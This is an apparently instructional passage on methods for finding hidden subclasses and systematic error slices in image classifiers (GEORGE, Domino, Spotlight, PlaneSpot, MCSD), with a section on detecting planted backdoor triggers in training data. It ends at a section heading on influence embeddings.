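Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for when a classifier performs unevenly across a class's hidden subclasses, which are distinct kinds of example without their own labels. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, developers seeking approval from the US regulator need to evaluate performance on relevant subsets, which requires metadata that identifies them. Without such metadata, clustering the representations of a class's examples can suggest possible subsets. This takes less work than SpRAy because it needs no attribution maps, but it gives weaker evidence of what the classifier relied on.

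The analyst clusters each class separately because the differences between classes would otherwise dominate. Training pushes the classes apart in the network's last layers, so k-means run on all the data would reduce its sum of squared distances most by separating them. If two equally large classes have centres 10 units apart, the difference between them contributes 10²/4 = 25 to the variance. A subclass that makes up 2% of one class, and so 1% of the data, adds only about 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 if it lies 5 units from the rest of its class. With two centres, k-means would return the class labels, which the analyst already has.

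### Chest drains and bone X-rays

For each class, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the test images' feature vectors from just before the softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. They ran k-means on these vectors with k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they returned the one whose centres were farthest apart. K-means therefore forms the clusters without using the errors, which only affect which clusters the analyst sees.

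In the pneumothorax class, 80% of the images show a chest drain. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so an analyst who opened the high-error cluster would mostly see untreated patients. The difference matters because 90% of the classifier's pneumothorax predictions were correct for patients with a drain, but only 60% for patients without one. However, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues already knew about the drains, because a radiologist had noticed the pattern while looking through the classifier's mistakes. The clusters show that the method can recover a known subclass, which is easier than recognising an unknown one.

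The same procedure gave no meaningful separation on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative joint disease in 12% and 8%. Since joint disease makes up 43% of the "abnormal" class, most cases were apparently in clusters that the procedure did not return. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because clustering only the "abnormal" class misses joint disease cases mislabelled "normal".

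The minimum of 100 images per cluster keeps the error rates stable but excludes small subclasses. In a set of pelvic X-rays that a radiologist had sorted into subclasses by hand, a classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical ones. There were 38 subtle fractures and 81 cervical ones, so the procedure would have discarded a cluster containing only one of these subclasses.

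### A rare subclass that disappears at k = 2

Lowering the size limit may not help, because k-means often fails to isolate a small group. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, each described by two numbers. The first number reflects the background, so 490 ordinary images lie at (−2, 0) and another 490 at (2, 0). The remaining 20 images form a subclass at (2, 10), far from everything else.

| Split with k = 2 | Cluster sizes | Sum of squared distances |
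|---|---|---|
| By background | 490 and 510 | (490 × 20 / 510) × 10² = 1,922 |
| Rare subclass on its own | 980 and 20 | 980 × 2² = 3,920 |

K-means splits by background because that split has the lower sum. The subclass would have to be more than 14.3 units from the nearest ordinary images, instead of 10, for the second split to have the lower sum.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 10 images in each ordinary group and 12 of the 20 rare images. The error rate in the subclass is 60%, but the two clusters have error rates of 10/490 = 2.0% and 22/510 = 4.3%, and few people would investigate a gap of 2.3 points. With k = 3, the subclass gets its own cluster. But real classes also vary in pose, lighting and many other ways, and extra centres tend to go to these larger sources of variation first.

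### GEORGE

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) developed GEORGE, a method that finds hidden subclasses and then retrains the classifier to do better on them. They had seen standard clustering miss small groups, even well-separated ones.

GEORGE first trains an ordinary classifier and takes the activations of its second-to-last layer. It reduces them to two dimensions with UMAP, or to a single number that records where each example lies relative to the classifier's decision boundary. It then clusters each class with a Gaussian mixture, which describes every cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread. It tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette. The silhouette of an example is

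s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the example clearly belongs where it is, and a value near 0 means that it could almost as well belong to the neighbouring cluster.

The average silhouette can hide a small group. If the class in the example above is split by background, the 20 rare images have a silhouette of 0.11, but the average over all 1,000 images is 0.93. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a separate cluster if it meets a minimum size and its images have a higher silhouette than before. The rare images would pass the silhouette test, since they have a silhouette of 1 as a separate cluster. Sohoni and colleagues skipped this step when they used the single-number description, because the step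 tended to create strange splits.

Choosing a large k also finds small groups, but it breaks up the big ones. In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits by whether they were below five, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data. The final accuracy on the worst-classified digit was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

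#### Retraining for the worst cluster

The last step trains a new classifier with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. An example from Sohoni and colleagues shows why this helps. The positive class has a large subclass around (4, 4) and a small one around (−4, 2), and the negative class has a large subclass around (−4, −4) and a small one around (4, −2). If the small subclasses are rare enough, ordinary training ends up close to the score x₁ + x₂, where a positive value means the positive class. The score at the centre of the small positive subclass is −4 + 2 = −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. Training for the worst group instead leads to the score −x₁ + 4x₂, which is 12 at the centres of both positive subclasses and −12 at the centres of both negative ones.

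The table compares performance on the hidden subclasses after ordinary training, after GEORGE, and after Group DRO with the true subclass labels. The first two rows give worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits below five or not, with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, blond or not | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a coloured patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
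| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. Across the four datasets, it cut worst-group error by 22% on average, while using the true subclass labels cut it by 51%.

The clusters behind these gains were often far from pure. In every Waterbirds run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. That is enough for retraining, which only needs the subclass to count for more than before, but it is much less useful to a person looking through the cluster for a common theme. Clustering separated the 8s better, although they made up only 1.2% of their class. In 80% of the runs, one cluster held at least 74% of the 8s, and they were more than half of that cluster.

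Even impure clusters can reveal that a classifier performs poorly on part of the data. The ordinary CelebA classifier was 95.7% accurate overall but 56.7% accurate on the worst cluster. Its accuracy on the true worst group was lower, at 40.3%, so the worst cluster can understate the problem.

GEORGE also found subclasses that nobody had labelled. In 60% of the runs on digits, it split the 7s into two styles of handwriting. On the skin lesions, 70% of the runs produced a benign cluster in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other benign cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on this subclass. Retraining did not help, even with the true subclass labels, and the researchers suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify. The finding can still help a clinic choose the score above which it refers a patient,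 because a threshold based on the overall figures would miss more cancers than intended among the difficult cases.

### When the features lose the subclass

Sohoni and colleagues argue that a gap in accuracy between two subclasses guarantees some separation between them. The prediction depends only on the features, so if both subclasses had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. If two equally large subclasses have accuracies of 90% and 60%, then 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of the misclassified examples belong to the second subclass.

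This guarantee is weaker for a rare subclass. In the example with 1,000 images, only 12 of the 32 errors (38%) come from the subclass, though it makes up just 2% of the class. There is no guarantee if the classifier is equally accurate on both subclasses, as it may be when an artefact supports the right answer. The same problem arises in training data that the network has fitted perfectly. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers got better clusters from a network trained with a heavy penalty on large weights.

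How clearly the subclasses separate also depends on the type of network. A small convolutional network and a fully connected network were each trained only to classify digits as below five or not. The individual digits formed clear clusters in the convolutional network's features, but were much less separated in those of the fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

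On CelebA, the classifier's own features barely separated blond men from blond women. When the researchers instead clustered representations from BiT, the pretrained image model, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%, almost as high as with the true subclass labels. But BiT did worse than the classifier's own features on the other three datasets, and its clusters never isolated the 8s. It is hard to choose between the two without subclass labels. BiT had the lower silhouette score even on CelebA, so an analyst relying on it would have rejected the better representation.

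Wrong class labels are another limitation. When the researchers deliberately corrupted labels, GEORGE worked well only if a class had fewer mislabelled examples than its smallest subclass had members. Beyond that point, a real subclass is hard to tell from a group of mislabelled examples.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor attack creates a hidden subclass on purpose. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some images from other classes, relabels them as a target class and puts them in the training data. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but predicts the target class for images that contain the trigger. The planted images are a mislabelled minority within the target class.

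*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses activations from the last hidden layer to find images that an attacker has planted in a class. Clean images activate features of the target class, while planted images activate features of their original class and of the trigger. The analyst reduces the dimensionality of the activations, splits each class in two with k-means, and treats the smaller cluster as suspect because an attacker usually plants only a few images.

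*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means set to find two clusters always returns two, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. The analyst has to judge whether the split is real, for instance by its silhouette score. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested this score on triggers that work against networks nobody has attacked. Sets with and without triggered images had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored among the highest. A clean class may have two natural subclasses, which is useful to know but is not a sign of an attack.

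Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the split and give each example a score. Let R(x_i) be the representation of example i, R̄ the average representation of its class, and v the direction of length 1 along which the class varies most. The outlier score is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

The analyst sets an upper limit on how many examples an attacker could have planted, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of each class's ranking, and retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 planted images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. The method often removed every planted image, and after retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method did not work on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak.

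In the example with 1,000 images, the score finds the rare subclass that k-means with k = 2 misses. The direction v follows the background but tilts slightly towards the rare subclass, whose members score 13.8, while no ordinary image scores above 4.2. This result depends on all the rare images having the same background. If half of them were at (−2, 10) and half at (2, 10), v would follow the background alone and every image would score exactly 4.

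Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the score is reliable. If a group makes up a share ε of the class, and neither the group nor the rest has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The distance must be about 17σ for a group of 2% and about 8σ for a group of 10%. In the example σ is 2, so the guarantee would require a distance of about 35 units, compared with 10 in the version where the score fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant.

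Natural artefacts are harder to detect because the images that contain them usually have the right label. Anders and colleagues used the spectral score in their patch experiment, and it found patched images that were mislabelled but failed on correctly labelled ones. They explain that the score detects images that look odd for their class, such as a patched frog labelled as an aeroplane, not the patch itself.

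The explanation is plausible, but the two tests differed in the size of the patched group as well as in the labels, and size may account for some of the difference in their results. In one dataset, the researchers patched a quarter of the aeroplanes. In the other, they patched and relabelled a tenth of all images, which would make up about half of the enlarged aeroplane class.

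## Finding groups of errors by clustering representations and mistakes together

Clustering a class groups similar examples, but these groups need not contain more errors than the rest of the class. Listing the examples with the highest loss is another option, but these often have nothing in common. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined such lists for several models. On ImageNet, the images with the highest loss had little structure, and many had unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a piece of pizza in a tree. For a language model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the worst errors were almost all reviews whose star rating contradicted the text.

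A useful slice needs a high error rate and examples that share a property, but strongly favouring one usually weakens the other. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that ordinary clustering often fails when each example's loss is simply appended to its representation as one more number, probably because the other numbers outweigh it. If two representations differ by 1 in each of 512 entries, their squared distance is 512, and a difference of 1 in the loss only raises it to 513. Error-aware methods use different ways to give mistakes more influence.

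### Domino

Domino first passes each held-out example through an encoder, a model that turns an input into a representation. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained to place images close to their captions in a shared space. This space also holds representations of phrases, which Domino later uses to describe its slices. If a representation has more than 256 entries, Domino uses PCA to reduce it to 128 entries.

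The next step fits a Gaussian mixture, as GEORGE does, and treats each cluster, or source, as a candidate slice. Besides its share of the data and its cloud in the representation space, a source has its own frequencies for the labels and for the classifier's predictions. Domino looks for the sources that maximise

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

Here z_i is the representation of example i, y_i its label, ŷ_i the classifier's prediction and S_j the event that the example comes from source j. The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and the prediction relative to the representation. With γ = 0, the formula describes an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternately calculating the probability that each example comes from each source and re-estimating each source from the examples, weighted by those probabilities.

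Suppose a classifier that detects cars has missed one. The image could have come from either of two equally large sources, A and B. Both contain only cars, but the classifier misses half of the cars in A and a tenth of those in B. The label and prediction factors therefore multiply to 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The image looks more like the cars in B, so the position factor is 1,000 times larger for B than for A.

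| γ | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | B, by 200 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 1,000 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000001 | A, by about 9,800 to 1 |

The image moves to the other cloud at a γ of about 4.3, where 5^γ reaches 1,000. Odds of 1,000 to 1 from position alone are not extreme, because Domino treats each dimension separately and an advantage of 5.5% in each of 128 dimensions multiplies to nearly 1,000. This helps explain why Eyuboglu and colleagues needed a weight as large as 10. They advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and raise it if they contain too few errors.

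When the researchers started from k-means on the representations, the slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions. Domino therefore starts each source from one cell of the confusion matrix, which counts examples by label and prediction. A cell might contain missed cars or false alarms, for example. Domino fits 25 sources and scores each one by the absolute difference between its label and prediction frequencies, summed over the classes. It returns the sources with the highest scores. In the example, all of A's labels are "car" but only half of its predictions are, so A scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while B scores 0.2.

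This ranking can miss a slice in which every prediction is wrong. If half of a slice consists of missed cars and the other half of false alarms, "car" makes up half of the labels and half of the predictions, so the slice scores 0. Starting from separate cells makes such a slice less likely but does not rule it out.

A more common problem is that a large γ can split a real group into its errors and its correct predictions. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, accuracy on that slice is 0%, and a developer might conclude that the classifier fails on all such pictures. With a very large γ, the slices approach the cells of the confusion matrix. For failures deliberately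 created through a correlation, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that using those cells alone as slices worked better than the mixture model, presumably because the errors in them already share a cause.

Besides the car interiors described earlier, Domino returned a slice of racing cars that the same network tended to miss. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a self-driving company may not care about pictures of car interiors, while a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars. Neither the likelihood nor the ranking reflects these priorities, so the developer has to decide which slices matter.

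### Spotlight

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, does not divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one region where the average loss is high. The inputs are each example's loss ℓ_i and its representation x_i from the classifier's last hidden layer. A spotlight has a centre μ and a parameter τ that makes it narrower as it grows, and each example gets the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0).

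The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. The method adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ_i k_i ℓ_i / Σ_i k_i, with the condition that Σ_i k_i ≥ S.

The minimum size S is the most important setting, because without it the spotlight would shrink to the single worst example. Suppose three examples at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line each have a loss of 2. A mislabelled example at position 10 has a loss of 3, and its neighbours at 9 and 11 have a loss of 0. Without a minimum size, the best spotlight covers only the mislabelled example. If S is 2, that example can supply at most half of the total weight, so a spotlight around it has an average loss of at most 1.5. A spotlight centred on position 1 with τ = 0.5 gives its three examples weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and has a higher average loss of 2.

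To find more slices, the method reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again. In the worked example, the three losses fall to 1, 0 and 1, and the second spotlight lands on the mislabelled example.

d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show a theme and the largest were too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images, which a person can scan quickly, and 5% for other data, where they had to rely on summary statistics. If a subpopulation is smaller than this, its spotlight has to take in other examples as well.

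They tested the method on a network trained to predict perceived gender from FairFace, a dataset of 100,000 face photographs. The first five spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no access to the labels for age and race, and the dataset has no labels for the other properties. The images in each of GEORGE's three worst clusters varied in camera angle, lighting and whether the face was hidden, and had little in common except the class label.

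Spotlight can also find groups that span several classes, because it does not cluster each class separately. On ImageNet, it returned images of tools and images of dogs, where the network recognised the general kind of object but had trouble with the exact label. On the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had learned only from English sentences.

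To test whether the loss term is necessary, the researchers fitted ordinary Gaussian mixtures with enough clusters that each was typically about as large as a spotlight. On faces, ImageNet and film ratings, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the reviews, two clusters had a higher average loss than the first spotlight but fewer members. Plain clustering tended either to split a high-loss region between clusters or to find a smaller one.

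The results on 6,000 chest X-rays were less convincing. The spotlights picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both groups were also easy to see among the images with the highest losses. The researchers had no training in radiology and could not tell whether the images in the other spotlights had anything in common.

Spotlight cannot distinguish missed cars from false alarms, since both have a high loss, so it may group them together. The representation can cause a more serious problem. D'Eon and colleagues warn that if a bird classifier relies on the background, its features mostly describe backgrounds, and moving the spotlight hardly changes the mix of bird types. Waterbirds on land then lie among the landbirds, whose low losses reduce the spotlight's average loss. Domino should do better here because its likelihood includes the labels, which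 help separate the two kinds of bird.

### PlaneSpot

PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, reduces a classifier's features to two dimensions so that they don't outweigh the information about errors. It works on one class at a time, taking features from the second-to-last layer and mapping them with scvis, a technique developed for identifying cell types. It then scales both map coordinates to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w.

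The setting w controls the balance between errors and coherence. Two images at the same point on the map with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 end up 0.8w apart, which is most of the width of the map when w = 1. With w = 0, the errors have no influence, and with a very large w, the clusters become bands of equal confidence in which the images may look nothing alike. Because confidence is continuous, a prediction that was only just right stays close to one that was only just wrong, which should make PlaneSpot less likely to return the errors without the similar images that the classifier got right.

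The method then fits Gaussian mixtures to the three coordinates and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. In the opening example of 1,000 images, the group of 50 has 30 errors and scores 0.6 × 30 = 18. The other 950 images have 38 errors and score 0.04 × 38 = 1.5. A cluster of three images, all misclassified, would score 3, so a tiny cluster does not rank first just because every prediction in it is wrong.

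The two-dimensional map is the weak point, because it may lose a property that separates two groups in 512 dimensions. But it also lets an analyst see when the clustering has split or merged a group.

### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues put the loss and the coherence into one objective. They first needed a way to measure coherence without labels for the true groups. The natural candidate is variance, the average squared distance from the centre, but it can give the wrong answer. In CelebA, the representations of blond men vary more (39.6) than those of all blond people (36.2), although blond men have more in common. The researchers therefore count links in a nearest-neighbour graph, similar to the one in SpRAy. Let q_ij be 1 if example j is among the k nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is

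C = (1 / size of the slice) × Σ q_ij, summed over all pairs i and j in the slice.

A slice's compactness is the number of a member's k nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice, averaged over all members. The experiments used k = 10, so the maximum was 10. Compactness rose with each move from a broad group in CelebA to a narrower one inside it.

Their method, MCSD, takes the loss ℓ_i of each held-out example and a neighbour graph built from CLIP representations. It gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

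Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij, with the condition that Σ_i w_i ≤ αn,

where n is the number of examples and α the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The first term favours errors and the second favours examples that are neighbours of each other. An optimisation program finds the weights, and the αn examples with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose the slice can hold three examples. Three isolated errors have a loss of 3 each and no links to each other. Three neighbours have losses of 2, 2 and 1, and each is linked to the other two, which makes six links. The isolated errors score 9 whatever λ is, and the neighbours score 5 + 6λ. With λ = 0.5 the isolated errors score higher, 9 to 8, and with λ = 1 the neighbours score higher, 11 to 9.

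To choose λ, Yu and colleagues run the method on half of the validation data and apply the result to the other half. They keep the value with the highest compactness among those where the slice's accuracy is at least 15 points below the overall accuracy. On blond people in CelebA, increasing λ from 0 to 2 raised the compactness from 2.94 to 8.09, while the accuracy in the slice only rose from 27.8% to 33.8%. The lowest accuracy, 18.1%, was at λ = 0.8. The accuracy is measured on new images, which a small network assigns to the slice after learning from the first set. Selecting purely by loss (λ = 0) probably did not give the lowest accuracy because a random assortment of errors gives the network little to learn from.

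The size α matters as much as λ, and Yu and colleagues set it from experience, at 5% for validation sets with fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones. They prove that the best solution always fills this quota, since losses and links are never negative. MCSD therefore returns αn examples even if the classifier has no systematic failure, and it adds unrelated examples to a subpopulation smaller than αn. The objective also doesn't require the slice to be a single group. Two separate groups of 50 can have as many internal links as one group of 100, so a slice may combine two unrelated failures.

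The table compares the four methods on faces from CelebA, chest X-rays from CheXpert, and online comments from CivilComments. Each pair gives the accuracy in the slice (lower is better) and the compactness (higher is better).

| Class searched | Accuracy in the class | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4% | 26.3% / 5.71 | 34.6% / 6.07 | 68.4% / 2.92 | 33.8% / 8.09 |
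| People without blond hair | 98.2% | 65.9% / 3.35 | 82.1% / 3.58 | 93.6% / 1.13 | 75.7% / 5.54 |
| X-rays of ill patients | 45.5% | 19.5% / 2.10 | 31.5% / 1.53 | 42.8% / 3.66 | 31.5% / 4.70 |
| X-rays of healthy patients | 91.0% | 64.9% / 4.70 | 88.4% / 2.82 | 69.5% / 3.17 | 63.3% / 4.87 |
| Toxic comments | 61.2% | 48.6% / 5.10 | 56.1% / 5.98 | 46.3% / 1.65 | 25.2% / 8.56 |

MCSD has the highest compactness in every row, but the comparison favours it because it is the only method that maximises this measure. PlaneSpot may have been at a disadvantage on the images, because Plumb and colleagues designed it for the classifier's own features, whereas Yu and colleagues used CLIP's.

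The images are better evidence. Everyone in a sample from MCSD's slice of blond people was a man, compared with just over half in Domino's slice. Among people without blond hair, MCSD returned women in vintage-style photographs, a group that CelebA doesn't label. The sampled X-rays all showed the frontal view for ill patients and the left side for healthy ones. MCSD also did best on planted failures.

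MCSD and Spotlight only need a loss, so they can also be used for object detection. In driving scenes, MCSD found a slice of night-time pictures in which the average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. Both methods are slower than PlaneSpot and Domino. On 16,811 face images, MCSD took 171 seconds, Spotlight 93, PlaneSpot 45 and Domino 26.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the slices could help fix the classifier. They added images of blond men and the vintage-style slice to the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%.

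### The choice of encoder

The classifier's own features may have lost the property that explains the errors, and both CLIP and BiT did better than these features on natural images.

To isolate the effect of the encoder, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. They made the predictions less accurate inside a chosen group and spread the remaining errors evenly, so that the chosen group was very likely the only underperforming one. The table shows the average precision at 10 for the mixture model with different encoders.

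| Data | Encoder trained with text | Encoder trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | CLIP: 0.570 | BiT: about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT: 0.765 | BiT: 0.695 |
| Recordings of brain activity (EEG) | variant of CLIP: 0.697 | seizure classifier: 0.532 |

Stanford AI Lab summarises the advantage of encoders trained with text as at least 9 percentage points. This overstates the advantage, which was 7 points on the X-rays, and with trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP was no better than BiT. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the text, because ConVIRT had learned from X-rays and reports in the same hospital collection, while BiT is a general image model. On the EEG recordings, the 95% confidence intervals of the two encoders just overlap.

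An outside encoder has the opposite weakness, because it may represent differences that the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier fails on blurred pictures, most of which were taken at night. An encoder that represents time of day strongly and blur weakly would produce a coherent slice of night scenes with many errors, but collecting sharp night-time pictures would not fix them. The most visible property that the members of a slice share may not be the cause of their errors.

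Encoders can themselves rely on artefacts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied this with BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

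Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, on chest X-rays from a large hospital archive and a smaller, mixed collection that included COVID-19 cases. PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 images as similar because both had text written on them. A classifier built on its representations reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from the archive correctly, but in the mixed collection it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the images without it.

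CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck. On pictures of fish, all three relied on the people in the picture and hardly responded to the fish. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they used only fish pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR.

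They did not test slice discovery, but CLIP should help in a search for watermarks because it places pictures with similar text close together. It could also produce slices of pictures that have only their text in common. A failure on one species of fish would be hard to find with an encoder that mostly records the people holding the fish.

As a precaution, analysts can repeat the search with an encoder trained in a different way. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on the images of blond people with two versions of CLIP and with a network trained on ImageNet labels. The slices had accuracies of 33.8%, 29.3% and 32.8% respectively, and the sampled images were coherent each time. If a slice appears with only one encoder, the analyst should check whether the shared property is an artifact of that encoder.

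### Performance gaps that patient metadata did not show

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether Domino can reveal classifier failures on medical images that a breakdown by age, sex or other metadata would miss. The researchers removed the label term from Domino's likelihood, so it uses only an image's representation and the classifier's output. A hospital can then assign new patients to groups before knowing the correct diagnosis. They fitted 15 groups on validation data and measured the classifier's accuracy on each group in separate test data.

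A first experiment added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. Each artefact appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the positive training images and on 40%, 30% or 20% of the negative ones, respectively. In the test data, each appeared on half of the positive images and half of the negative ones. The experiment treated the lines as known metadata and the tag as hidden. Splitting the test images by the lines missed most of the performance gap. Domino was given no information about either artefact, but its purer groups had accuracies close to those of the true subgroups.

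They then used the original images without added artefacts. The CheXpertPlus test set, used for detecting an enlarged heart, had 22,281 images with 20 metadata attributes. Domino consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were at around 90%. None of the groups in the metadata analysis performed this poorly. On SLICE-3D, a skin lesion dataset with 68,496 test images, one group had an accuracy of 5%.

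The weight γ strongly affected these results. As γ increased, the gap between the best and worst groups grew before the groups became less coherent. Bissoto and colleagues chose the value just before coherence dropped sharply, which was 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions.

The group with 5% accuracy contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier was right on about 37 of the 738 images and must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so most of the lesions that a classifier calls malignant are likely to be false alarms. With γ = 50, the clustering may have mainly collected those predictions, which would make the low accuracy less surprising. Comparing the group's accuracy with the accuracy on all lesions that the classifier called malignant would help test this. If the two are similar, the group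 adds little information. The gap between the best and worst of 15 groups also tends to be larger than the gap between two groups, such as men and women, even by chance.

The artefact experiment is stronger evidence because the true subgroups were known. The X-ray results are hard to explain by rare positives alone, but the researchers could not say what the patients in the worst groups had in common. The groups did not match sex, age, ethnicity or the other recorded attributes well. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images, gave similar gaps and coherence to ordinary CLIP, although Eyuboglu and colleagues had expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly. The skin lesion groups matched visible traits such as size and colour, but splitting the data by those traits did not reproduce the gaps.

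## Grouping errors that share a cause in the training data or the concepts

Domino and the other error-aware methods put two errors in one slice if an encoder places the images close together and the classifier got both wrong. The classifier can still get two similar images wrong for different reasons. Suppose a hospital adopts a fracture classifier that was trained at another hospital. The classifier may miss one fracture because it learned to rely on a trace that the training hospital's scanner left in images, and miss a very similar one because its training data had no patients of that patient's age. Fixing the first error calls for training images from more scanners, while fixing the second calls for images from patients of the missing age.

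*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) requires the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". It groups two errors together if the same training examples helped both predictions and the same examples harmed both. *CB-SLICE* groups errors in which the classifier misidentified the same properties on the way to its answer.

### The influence of one training example

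An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if a developer removed one training example and retrained the classifier. Retraining once for every training example would measure these changes directly, but it would take far too much computation.

Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. If training has reached a minimum, the gradients of the n training examples average to zero. Removing the training example z′ upsets this balance by g(z′)/n, and the parameters shift until the balance returns. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. To a first approximation the shift is H⁻¹g(z′)/n, and multiplying it by g(z) gives the change in the test loss. Without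 the constant 1/n, the influence of z′ on z is

I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

If the influence is positive, removing z′ would raise the test loss, so z′ was helping. If it is negative, z′ was doing harm.

The inverse Hessian matters because parameters move further in directions where the training loss is flat. For example, a model might have two parameters, with a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. If the training example has the gradient (2, −1) and the test example has (2, 1), their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, which suggests that the training example helps the model on the test example. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 4/4 − 1/0.25 = −3, which shows that the training example hurts the model on the test example.

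### Influence embeddings

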